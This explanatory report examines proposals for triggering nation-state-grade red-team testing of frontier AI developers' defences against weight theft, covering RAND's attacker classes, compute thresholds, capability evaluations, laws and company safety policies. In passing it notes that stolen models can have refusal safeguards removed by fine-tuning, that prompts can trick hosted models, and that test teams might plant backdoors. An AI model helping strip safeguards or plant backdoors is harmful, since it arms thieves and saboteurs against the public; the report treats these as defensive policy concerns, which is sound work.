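# Capability thresholds proposed as triggers for nation-state-grade security testing of AI developers

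## What state-grade security testing is and why proposals attach it to a trigger

State-grade security testing is a proposed check on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. A red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) would target a developer's networks, buildings, staff and suppliers with the skill, time and access of a leading state's intelligence service. The main purpose is to find out whether that state could steal the company's model weights. Such a test would be expensive and intrusive, so proposals usually tie it to a trigger, such as the training of a very large model or the discovery that a model can help someone build a weapon. If the trigger comes too late, a thief may have the weights before anyone has tested and repaired the defences.

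### What a thief gains from model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, computers adjust these numbers using a very large body of data. The weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, published by the US research organisation RAND, examines how to protect a model's weights. It focuses on the weights because nearly everything that goes into a model ends up in them. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A thief who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The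 thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, where it can monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. The developer also trains the model to decline certain requests, but Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that a thief can remove these safeguards with relatively few further training examples and keep the model's full capabilities. A user who tricks the developer's own copy with a clever prompt may get past the safeguards temporarily, but does not obtain an unconstrained model to keep and pass on.

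The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no documented theft of this sort up to December 2025, though RAND had already counted one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their day. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

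### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attacking operations by their people, time and money into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each according to the class of operation it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales and extends them to protecting research ideas.

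| Class | Approximate size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic attacks |
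| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops these groups and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
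| OC5 | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: a developer could plausibly claim that it stops most of these |

The people in an OC5 operation have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. They include hackers, recruiters of human spies and specialists in physical entry, and they can draw on state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations that a state ranks above all others. A developer therefore faces an OC5 attacker only once some government makes obtaining its weights one of those top priorities, and much of the argument about triggers is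 about when that will happen.

RAND based its security levels on a list of 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level at which the corresponding attacker could feasibly use the attack it protects against. Eight of the 38 attacks were rated infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a red team that used only criminals' methods would not test them.

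The top of the scale is also the least settled. SL5 calls for storing weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use, and for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being and thought developers would probably need help from the national-security community to reach it. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A checklist cannot settle a dispute that wide, but an attack by a sufficiently able team could at least narrow it, which is probably the best argument for testing in addition to writing standards.

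RAND's security levels already include red teaming. SL2 requires external reviews, SL3 adds attacks by an elite outside team with access to design and code, and SL4 requires red teamers with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. For SL5, RAND's overview adds a search for unknown flaws, which is much less than simulating a whole OC5 operation. RAND did not specify which developers should reach which level, or by when.

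### What an OC5-level test would include

No red team can spend years and a billion dollars on a rehearsal. Gekker and colleagues, who come from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other institutions, propose a way round this in their July 2026 paper: give the testers at the outset what a state would have obtained by its own efforts. The team would receive

- insider credentials, as though it had recruited or planted an employee;
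- network access of the kind that an attacker gains from a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about;
- physical access to the developer's facilities;
- full ("white-box") knowledge of how the system works.

Intelligence about what real adversaries can do would inform these assumptions. The exercise then starts from a situation that many companies would already consider a security failure, and tests whether the remaining layers of defense protect the weights. Testers can also target research secrets and the means of sabotaging important computing work.

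Gekker and colleagues want test specifications to provide for malicious code, malware, deception of staff, real or simulated human spying, and attempts to break into the buildings. They also want rules for when the testing team may work without the knowledge of the company's security staff, since a test that staff expect is a poor measure of whether they would notice a real attack. Some targets are specific to AI companies, such as the servers that run the models, the copies of a model saved during training, and internal AI tools that an intruder might exploit.

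Much of the proposal concerns money and permissions, because the authors think companies often underfund red teams or forbid the attacks most likely to work. A company can then claim to have passed a severe test while remaining vulnerable to theft. The authors suggest specifying the person-years of elite expertise and the operating budget that a valid test requires.

The exercise includes repairing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. The paper suggests, for example, a deadline of two weeks for repairing urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones, after which the team attacks again to check the repairs. A specification would also cover weaknesses that the team saw but could not exploit in the time available, and would state when a finding points to a fault in the overall design that patching cannot fix. The paper offers an agenda for writing these specifications and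 places no duty on any developer. It acknowledges that enforcing the deadlines would depend on company policy or regulation.

### Why the proposals turn to government teams

Gekker and colleagues judge that developers can generally buy red-team tests at the OC3 level and against some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They base this on their own expertise rather than a survey of vendors, but the definition of OC5 makes it hard to dispute. A private firm cannot readily acquire knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art or access that a state has built up over decades.

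A government has some of them, so the same paper proposes red teaming that a government leads or augments, possibly on a near-continuous basis, with rules agreed beforehand on the scope of each exercise, the handling of sensitive findings, and repairs. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly recommends that the US government fund periodic exercises in which expert teams attack AI systems at frontier companies, but those teams would try to corrupt a model, for example by planting a hidden backdoor, rather than steal it. *AI Integrity* also identifies a shortage of expertise that government sponsorship alone would not fix. Conventional red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, and specialists in those attacks may never have worked with a state's methods.

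Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, model evaluation and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of those three co-founded the company and hold equity in it. According to the disclosure, the recommendation to write specifications for top-tier red teaming matches Irregular's services and could enlarge its market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings, in which that recommendation came second for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The conflict seems less likely to have biased the finding about OC5 than the recommendation, since a seller of red teaming gains little by admitting that the industry cannot supply the highest grade, though it might still gain from a government programme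 that hires contractors.

### A security level, a test of the defences and a test of the model

Documents on this subject often speak of "security" and "testing" in ways that run three different things together.

A required security level is a rule or target for how strong a developer's protection must be. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is one example. It describes what a company would have to build to reach SL5, including isolated networks, shielded rooms and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Under the draft, each company decides which model capabilities require that protection.

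Frontier safety policies, the published rules in which developers match protections to capabilities, also set required levels of protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version of Anthropic's policy then in force. Its ASL-3 Security Standard covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not novel attack chains. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect against theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The company committed to evaluating its own measures, but the quoted rules do not require an attack by a state-grade team.

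Gekker and colleagues describe testing a developer's defences by actually trying to break in. If the testers succeed, they can show that a company has not reached the security level it claims. Failure to break in proves less, because a real state might have tried a method the testers didn't.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model's own abilities, such as whether it can find software flaws or help with a biological weapon. It is most easily confused with security testing when an intelligence agency runs it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic spying and codebreaking, was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing programme. The NSA might also be well placed to attack a developer's defences, but the programme tests models. Its testers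 could learn that a model is dangerous without learning how hard it would be to steal.

A policy can link model tests, tests of the developer's defences and required security levels, or it can contain only one of them. If they are linked, an alarming result from a model test might trigger a test of the defences, which would pass if they met the required security level.

### Why proposals use a trigger

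The most obvious reason for a trigger is that an OC5-level test would take person-years of work by some of the most sought-after specialists in the field, with little benefit to a developer whose models no state would make a top priority. Another reason is disruption, both from the test (malware on working systems, deception of staff, intruders in the building) and from the repairs that follow. RAND found that the SL4 and SL5 measures that most hinder productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial among its experts.

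Testers are scarce as well. Gekker and colleagues expect that specifications will have to compensate for the shortage of OC5 expertise, and a government with only one or two suitable teams must decide whom to test first. The last difficulty is access, because a private company would have to admit government attackers to its premises and hand over its designs and credentials, and the team's findings would show how to steal the weights. Gekker and colleagues want safeguards such as security-cleared assessors and strict handling of data, but insist that companies should not be able to block testing by citing trade secrecy. A trigger gives both sides a stated reason to accept these difficulties for a particular company at a particular time.

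Another argument for waiting is that an OC5 team testing a company that has yet to reach SL3 would mostly confirm known gaps. RAND also generally advises organisations to put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next. However, some measures at the highest level take years to put in place, and RAND makes an exception for organisations that must climb several levels quickly, advising them to start on the slow measures in parallel. An early test, even one the company is sure to fail, could show which of those measures matter most. *AI Integrity* cites an earlier government exercise in which even relatively unsophisticated attacks exposed weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure, and it argues for red teaming partly because such failures can create momentum for reform.

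The conditions on offer are of four kinds, with one alternative that dispenses with a condition:

- Under a training-compute trigger, testing starts when a developer uses, or plans to use, more than a set number of arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP) to train a model.
- Under a dangerous-capability trigger, testing starts when an evaluation shows that a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a serious cyberattack.
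- Under an AI R&D automation trigger, testing starts when AI systems do a stated part of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems.
- Under a designation trigger, testing starts when a national-security agency finds that a model has crossed a line, as the NSA Director can for a "covered frontier model" under US Executive Order 14409.
- Under a fixed date, testing starts on a day in the calendar, or repeats on a schedule, whatever the models can do by then.

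Some documents that use these conditions attach only a security level or a model test to them, not state-grade testing. In those cases, the conditions are only candidate triggers for such testing.

### Warning time and preparation time

Two lengths of time decide whether a trigger comes early enough. Warning time runs from the moment when someone observes the trigger to the moment when the weights become worth a top-priority theft by a state. Preparation time is what it takes to arrange a state-grade test, run it, repair what it finds and test again. In symbols:

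*W* = *t*(worth stealing) − *t*(trigger observed)

*P* = arranging + testing + repairing + retesting

A trigger is early enough if *W* ≥ *P*. *W* starts at observation because a model may cross a threshold weeks or months before anyone measures it. If the weights are already worth stealing by then, warning time is zero or negative, and even a fast and competent test comes late.

Preparation time depends on what the testers find. The suggested deadlines of two and four weeks suit a flaw that engineers can patch, but a fault in the hardware or the building can take much longer to fix. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing hardware that resists tampering by states. Thiergart and colleagues devote the first version of their standard to work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building secure facilities and buying hardware. Their Task Force wants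 developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The six-month target applies only if the slow work is already done, and it doesn't include time for testing. Gekker and colleagues list the duration of the attack among the things that a specification might set, but they propose no figure.

Some of this work can happen before any trigger. A government could approve red teams in advance and agree the rules of an exercise with each developer, and a developer could place early orders for the hardware that takes longest to obtain. Each step shortens *P*, which makes a later trigger acceptable. Without these steps, a trigger has to provide years of warning to leave time for the slowest repairs.

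## Training compute as the trigger

A trigger that has to give months or years of warning must depend on something a developer knows before the model exists. Training compute is the best candidate, because a company decides how large a model to train and on how much data, then reserves and pays for the computers, before it has a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for regulating by it. Training compute is easy to calculate, and with any given set of techniques, a developer cannot reduce it without weakening the model. A firm that rents out computers can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler add that a developer that knows a run will be large can put strong cybersecurity in place against theft before the run starts.

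### Counting the operations before a run

Researchers commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that take part in processing each token) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

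*C* ≈ 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and most American rules set theirs at 10^26. At a steady pace over 100 days, the example run would pass the European threshold on day 9, after about 8% of training, and the American threshold on day 84, after about 83%. The developer could calculate both dates from its training plan. This predictability is the main advantage of measuring compute, and waiting for either date would waste it.

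Training such a model takes too much hardware and money to happen by accident. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the example would take 50,000 chips nearly 13 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. They estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26-operation run would cost about $70 million, assuming a low price per chip-hour and excluding staff and other computing.

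### What the compute-based rules require

Since 2023, governments and legislators have used training-compute thresholds to trigger duties in at least eight laws, orders and bills. Most require the developer to test the model and either protect its weights or describe how it protects them, but none requires nation-state-grade testing of the developer's defences.

| Instrument | Compute line | Protection of the weights | Testing |
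|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023; revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Developers report their physical and cyber protections | Developers report the results of red teaming the model |
| Commerce Department reporting rule (US, proposed 2024) | 10^26 | Developers answer questions about their protections | Developers report the results of red teaming the model |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US, 2025; withdrawn the same year) | 10^26 | Export licences for private weights; security conditions for storage abroad | No state-grade test |
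| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (US Senate bill, 2024) | 10^26 | Cybersecurity standards for developers | Federal review of the model before release |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | 10^26 and $100 million of compute | Reasonable protections before training starts | Tests of the model; outside audits of compliance |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26, with the main duties on companies above $500 million in revenue | Developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Developers publish how they assess the model's dangers |
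| RAISE Act (New York, as the legislature passed it in 2025) | 10^26 and $100 million of compute, with a lower cost line for some distilled models | A written protocol describing protections | Procedures for testing the model |
| EU AI Act (2024), with its Code of Practice (2025) | 10^25 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Evaluations of the model; the code adds red teaming of the defences |

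Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to tell the government about their current and planned training and the measures protecting their model weights. They also had to report the results of "red-team testing", which meant looking for dangerous behaviour in the model, such as help with biological weapons. A company could therefore comply in full without anyone trying to break into its network. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require companies to take security measures, although having to report on them created pressure to do so.

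The Commerce Department's draft rule for carrying out the order, in the Federal Register (2024), suggests how early a compute trigger could work. Each quarter, a company would have reported any run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions, including any about weight protection. A run due to start on 1 November would first have appeared in the notice of 15 July, three and a half months ahead. In general, the government would have had three to six months' notice before a run started, provided that the company had settled its plans by then, and more time during the run before the weights were finished. A testing team could use those months to agree terms with the developer and begin work. The Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, so the reporting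 would not have been a large undertaking. But the rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the federal approach under the order that replaced it as largely voluntary.

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with weights more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* announced a new export control on the weights of certain advanced models that developers keep private. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the rule's training-compute threshold as 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* adds that the control exempted weights already freely available to the public, and that the rule set security conditions for storing advanced models in some foreign locations.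 Only the storage conditions are relevant here, because an export licence restrains the owner of the weights, not a thief. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau later announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May 2025.

California's SB 1047 had the better timing for a security trigger because it would have required protections before training began. It also expressly covered "advanced persistent threats", which are patient, well-funded attackers who often work for states. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added the $100 million cost test because cheaper computing would otherwise have brought ever more models under the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53,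 which he signed a year later, replaced the duty to protect model weights with a duty to publish how the company protects them. New York's legislature kept a reference to sophisticated attackers in the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

The EU AI Act comes closest to using training compute as a trigger for testing a developer's defences. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and requires adequate cybersecurity, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers may follow the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends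 to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which is roughly the range of RAND's SL3. It must also cover any other attackers the developer expects, so protection against states depends on the developer's own judgement. The code's assurance measures include red teaming of network and physical security, as well as outside security reviews where in-house expertise falls short. A commercial red team could carry out the red teaming, and the code does not require a state-grade one.

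### How well compute tracks danger

The usual objection to all these rules is that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere For AI made the same argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

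Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which the developers put at about 15 trillion for the Llama model and 3.5 trillion for Falcon. That gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so a 22-fold gap in size becomes a fivefold gap in compute. Hooker's point stands, because the smaller model still won with less compute. However, both models are well below every general-purpose threshold in the table, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models trained with the most compute, which are the ones a state might want most.

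Her objection to the specific numbers is harder to answer. She found no justification in any policy she examined for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise find nothing in the technical literature to suggest that catastrophic potential begins at 10^26. The thresholds are even harder to justify as triggers for state-grade testing, because none of them was an estimate of when a state would want a model's weights.

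Even a well-chosen line goes out of date. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours compute as a means of regulation, expects progress in hardware and software to erode many such rules. The effect of better training methods is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. Two years of improvement at illustrative rates of threefold and sixfold a year give:

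- 10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP
- 10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute needed for the capability falls below the European threshold after about 25 months at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate. At either rate, it falls below the American threshold almost immediately.

This drift probably matters less for theft than for misuse. By the time a smaller company can reproduce a capability with a tenth of the compute, the leading developers will usually have moved on, and a state has less reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal an old capability. The more serious case is a leading developer that uses better methods to build its best model so far without a larger training run.

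Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of prominent models, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. A trigger that applied only when a developer exceeded its previous largest training run would therefore probably have missed GPT-5.

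Ball and Ramakrishnan trace this change to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and which used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler had recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text, partly because later stages usually added about 1% more compute. That advice is now outdated, since by mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total. The EU Act's explanatory text already counts later training and the generation of artificial training data, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning.

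A wider definition also creates disputes about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it fails and restarts from a saved copy, and what "training" means for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. A company close to the threshold could choose whichever answers kept it below. These questions matter less for companies well above the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of counting is not critical, because the compute of the largest runs is growing about fourfold a year.

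Compute used to run a model poses a separate problem, because it does not count towards the training total however broadly a regulator defines training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold might match one above it if the user gives it enough computing time for each task. The gain is limited, since a GPT-4-level model running on 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. The paper considers counting this compute towards the threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend partly on how someone uses the model. If a state with large data centres stole the weights, it could get more out of the model than the developer's ordinary customers do, and a rule based on the developer's own usage would not account for this.

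Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train, though the EU Act's other criteria might still cover it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. These loopholes are narrower when the threshold triggers a test of the developer's defences than when it triggers a rule about the model. If one company owns both teacher and student, its networks and buildings are already in scope because of the teacher, but the loophole remains if a different company makes the student.

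Most figures for how far the leading models of 2026 sit above or below these lines are outside estimates, because their developers have generally not published training compute. Analysts infer it from what they know of a company's hardware, the length of a run and the model's size. Published figures were already scarce in July 2024, when Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported crossing 10^25. A trigger does not need public figures, and the EU Act requires developers to record training compute in documents that its regulators can request. The United States had a federal reporting duty that would have served the same purpose, until Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

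### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede much of the case against compute. They say that compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the prediction task it trains on), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect. They reply that Hooker misunderstands the threshold's purpose, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look. In their view, more exact but slower measures, such as evaluation results, should then be used to decide which protections a developer needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models.

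State-grade testing fits this scheme awkwardly. Heim and Koessler accept compute as a trigger for scrutiny, which includes such testing, but they also hold that crude measures should trigger only light, provisional duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the ground that a duty such as registering a model has little downside, whereas a state-grade test has a considerable one. The paper also suggests that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) objects to using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but that objection need not apply here, because a developer's defences can be tested without making that decision.

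Because the costs fall unevenly across the work, the preparations that can precede a test are easy to justify for a planned training run, even if the model turns out less capable than expected. The attack itself is much harder to justify on compute alone. Heim and Koessler do allow stricter duties where the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies, so a compute trigger for the full test would have to be near or above the size of the largest training runs at the time.

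A compute threshold needs regular revision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Many will share a developer, and one test can cover all of a company's weights, but a government with one or two OC5-grade teams would still need a higher threshold. Improving efficiency, meanwhile, is a reason to lower it. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so that it adjusts automatically. That would limit the number of models covered, but a developer could not know where its planned run would rank until its competitors had released their models, so the trigger would lose the early notice that makes compute attractive. Using the previous year's releases would restore that notice, but the threshold would lag behind the frontier.

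### Regulating by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would make regulation depend on the developer. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This approach suits security testing better than some of the other purposes they discuss, because the defences that a state-grade team attacks belong to a company and protect all its models. They offer the figure as an illustration and take no position on which duties should follow, so the proposal contains no test of the defences.

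Several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments concern security. A rule that covers particular models would miss a company that let a foreign adversary steal a valuable algorithm, or failed to vet a new employee who went on to sabotage its safety systems. It would also miss a large group of small models working together, each below the compute threshold. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and that spending still counts when the company moves from larger runs to reinforcement learning or distillation. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, few enough for a small number of government teams to test in turn.

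Spending also has weaknesses as a trigger. A company might spend $1 billion and produce nothing a state wants, while a rival with better methods spends less and produces something it does want. Companies can also dispute what counts as research spending, just as they can dispute what counts as training. And a company that passes the spending line will probably stay above it for years, so the line identifies whom to test but is little help in deciding when. A planned training run can provide a date. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combining such triggers, so that a property of one model brings the whole company under the rules. SB 53 already combines a compute line with a revenue line, but crossing both only obliges a company to publish and report.

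## Dangerous-capability evaluation results as the trigger

Evaluations measure a model's abilities directly, and Heim and Koessler prefer them to training compute as a basis for deciding on protections. Testers set tasks related to a particular harm and record how well the model does alone or how much it helps a person. If these results were the trigger, nobody would pay for a nation-state-grade security test until they suggested that a model was dangerous.

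### Agreeing on the response in advance

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) makes the main case for linking security to evaluation results. In an if-then commitment, a developer names an ability that it isn't yet ready to handle and the protections it will need if a model shows that ability. If the ability appears first, the developer stops advancing its models until the protections are ready. Chris Painter is policy director of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that develops dangerous-capability evaluations. METR worked out an early version of these commitments in 2023 and advises companies that write them.

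People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on such a commitment, because they need to agree only on a specific threat, a way to test for it and what to do if the test detects it. Those who think dangerous abilities are distant or imaginary have little to object to, because "if they are correct, then there are no interventions required". If the abilities arrive next year, as others expect, the company will already have thought through its response.

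Painter also reports that managers tend to see model development as essential to the business and security as worthwhile but optional. Once a policy requires better security for the next level of capability, weak security could delay the next model, and Painter has seen companies hire and spend more on security as a result.

The approach has spread widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published policies. Nine of them define capability thresholds, and eleven cover the security of model weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

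Different capabilities call for protection against different attackers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, requires security against most cybercrime groups and insiders once a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. For advanced cyber ability, it requires only that the company study possible catastrophic effects and then consider what security to adopt. It requires protection against top-priority state operations only for models that can automate AI research. The company must also hire an outside security organisation to audit each planned upgrade in its security level, though the audit need not include an attempt to break in.

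### Thresholds in three developers' policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link dangerous capabilities to security, but none of their policies makes the result of a biological, chemical or cyber evaluation a trigger for nation-state-grade security testing. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.4 (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* version 2 (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.0 (September 2025).

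| Developer | Chemical and biological thresholds | Cyber thresholds | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making weapons that could cause catastrophic damage; at a higher threshold, replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | None | ASL-3 or better at both thresholds; roughly SL4 at the higher one, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
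| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Critical: enabling experts to create highly dangerous new ones, or completing the whole process without human help | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: developing working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets | A set of security controls at High; no standard yet written for Critical |
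| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact cyberattacks that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Roughly SL2 recommended at both thresholds |

Anthropic discusses state attackers but does not commit to stopping them at its chemical and biological thresholds. Its policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and mentions SL4 only in the recommendations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, notes that ASL-3 still does not cover states' novel attack chains. Anthropic maintains that no frontier developer can currently stop such attacks.

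Anthropic is working on stronger security without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by October 2026 it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much isolation would slow the work. It had not built physical security to match, and it does not promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

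"Red-teaming" in Anthropic's policy mostly means attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help. The October roadmap describes an automated system that did this at least as well as the best human entrant in all 24 comparisons, but the system tests a model's safeguards, not the protection of its weights.

Outside reviewers have a similarly limited role. They read the company's Risk Report, a periodic assessment of its models' dangers, and publish comments. Anthropic must seek this review only when a model crosses its AI R&D threshold and the public report has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests it, so a biological evaluation result alone doesn't require it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. He also finds it odd that the core threats omit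 cyber risks, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

OpenAI's framework is more demanding on cyber. It requires security controls to be in place while the company develops a High model, and safeguards against a Critical model's dangers must also begin during development, whatever the plans for release. But it does not match the High controls to a RAND level, so it is unclear which class of attacker those controls should stop. OpenAI may bring in third parties to evaluate a model or stress-test its safeguards when it judges that a release warrants it, but the framework does not require a government team to attack the company's defences. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws, but described the older document as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

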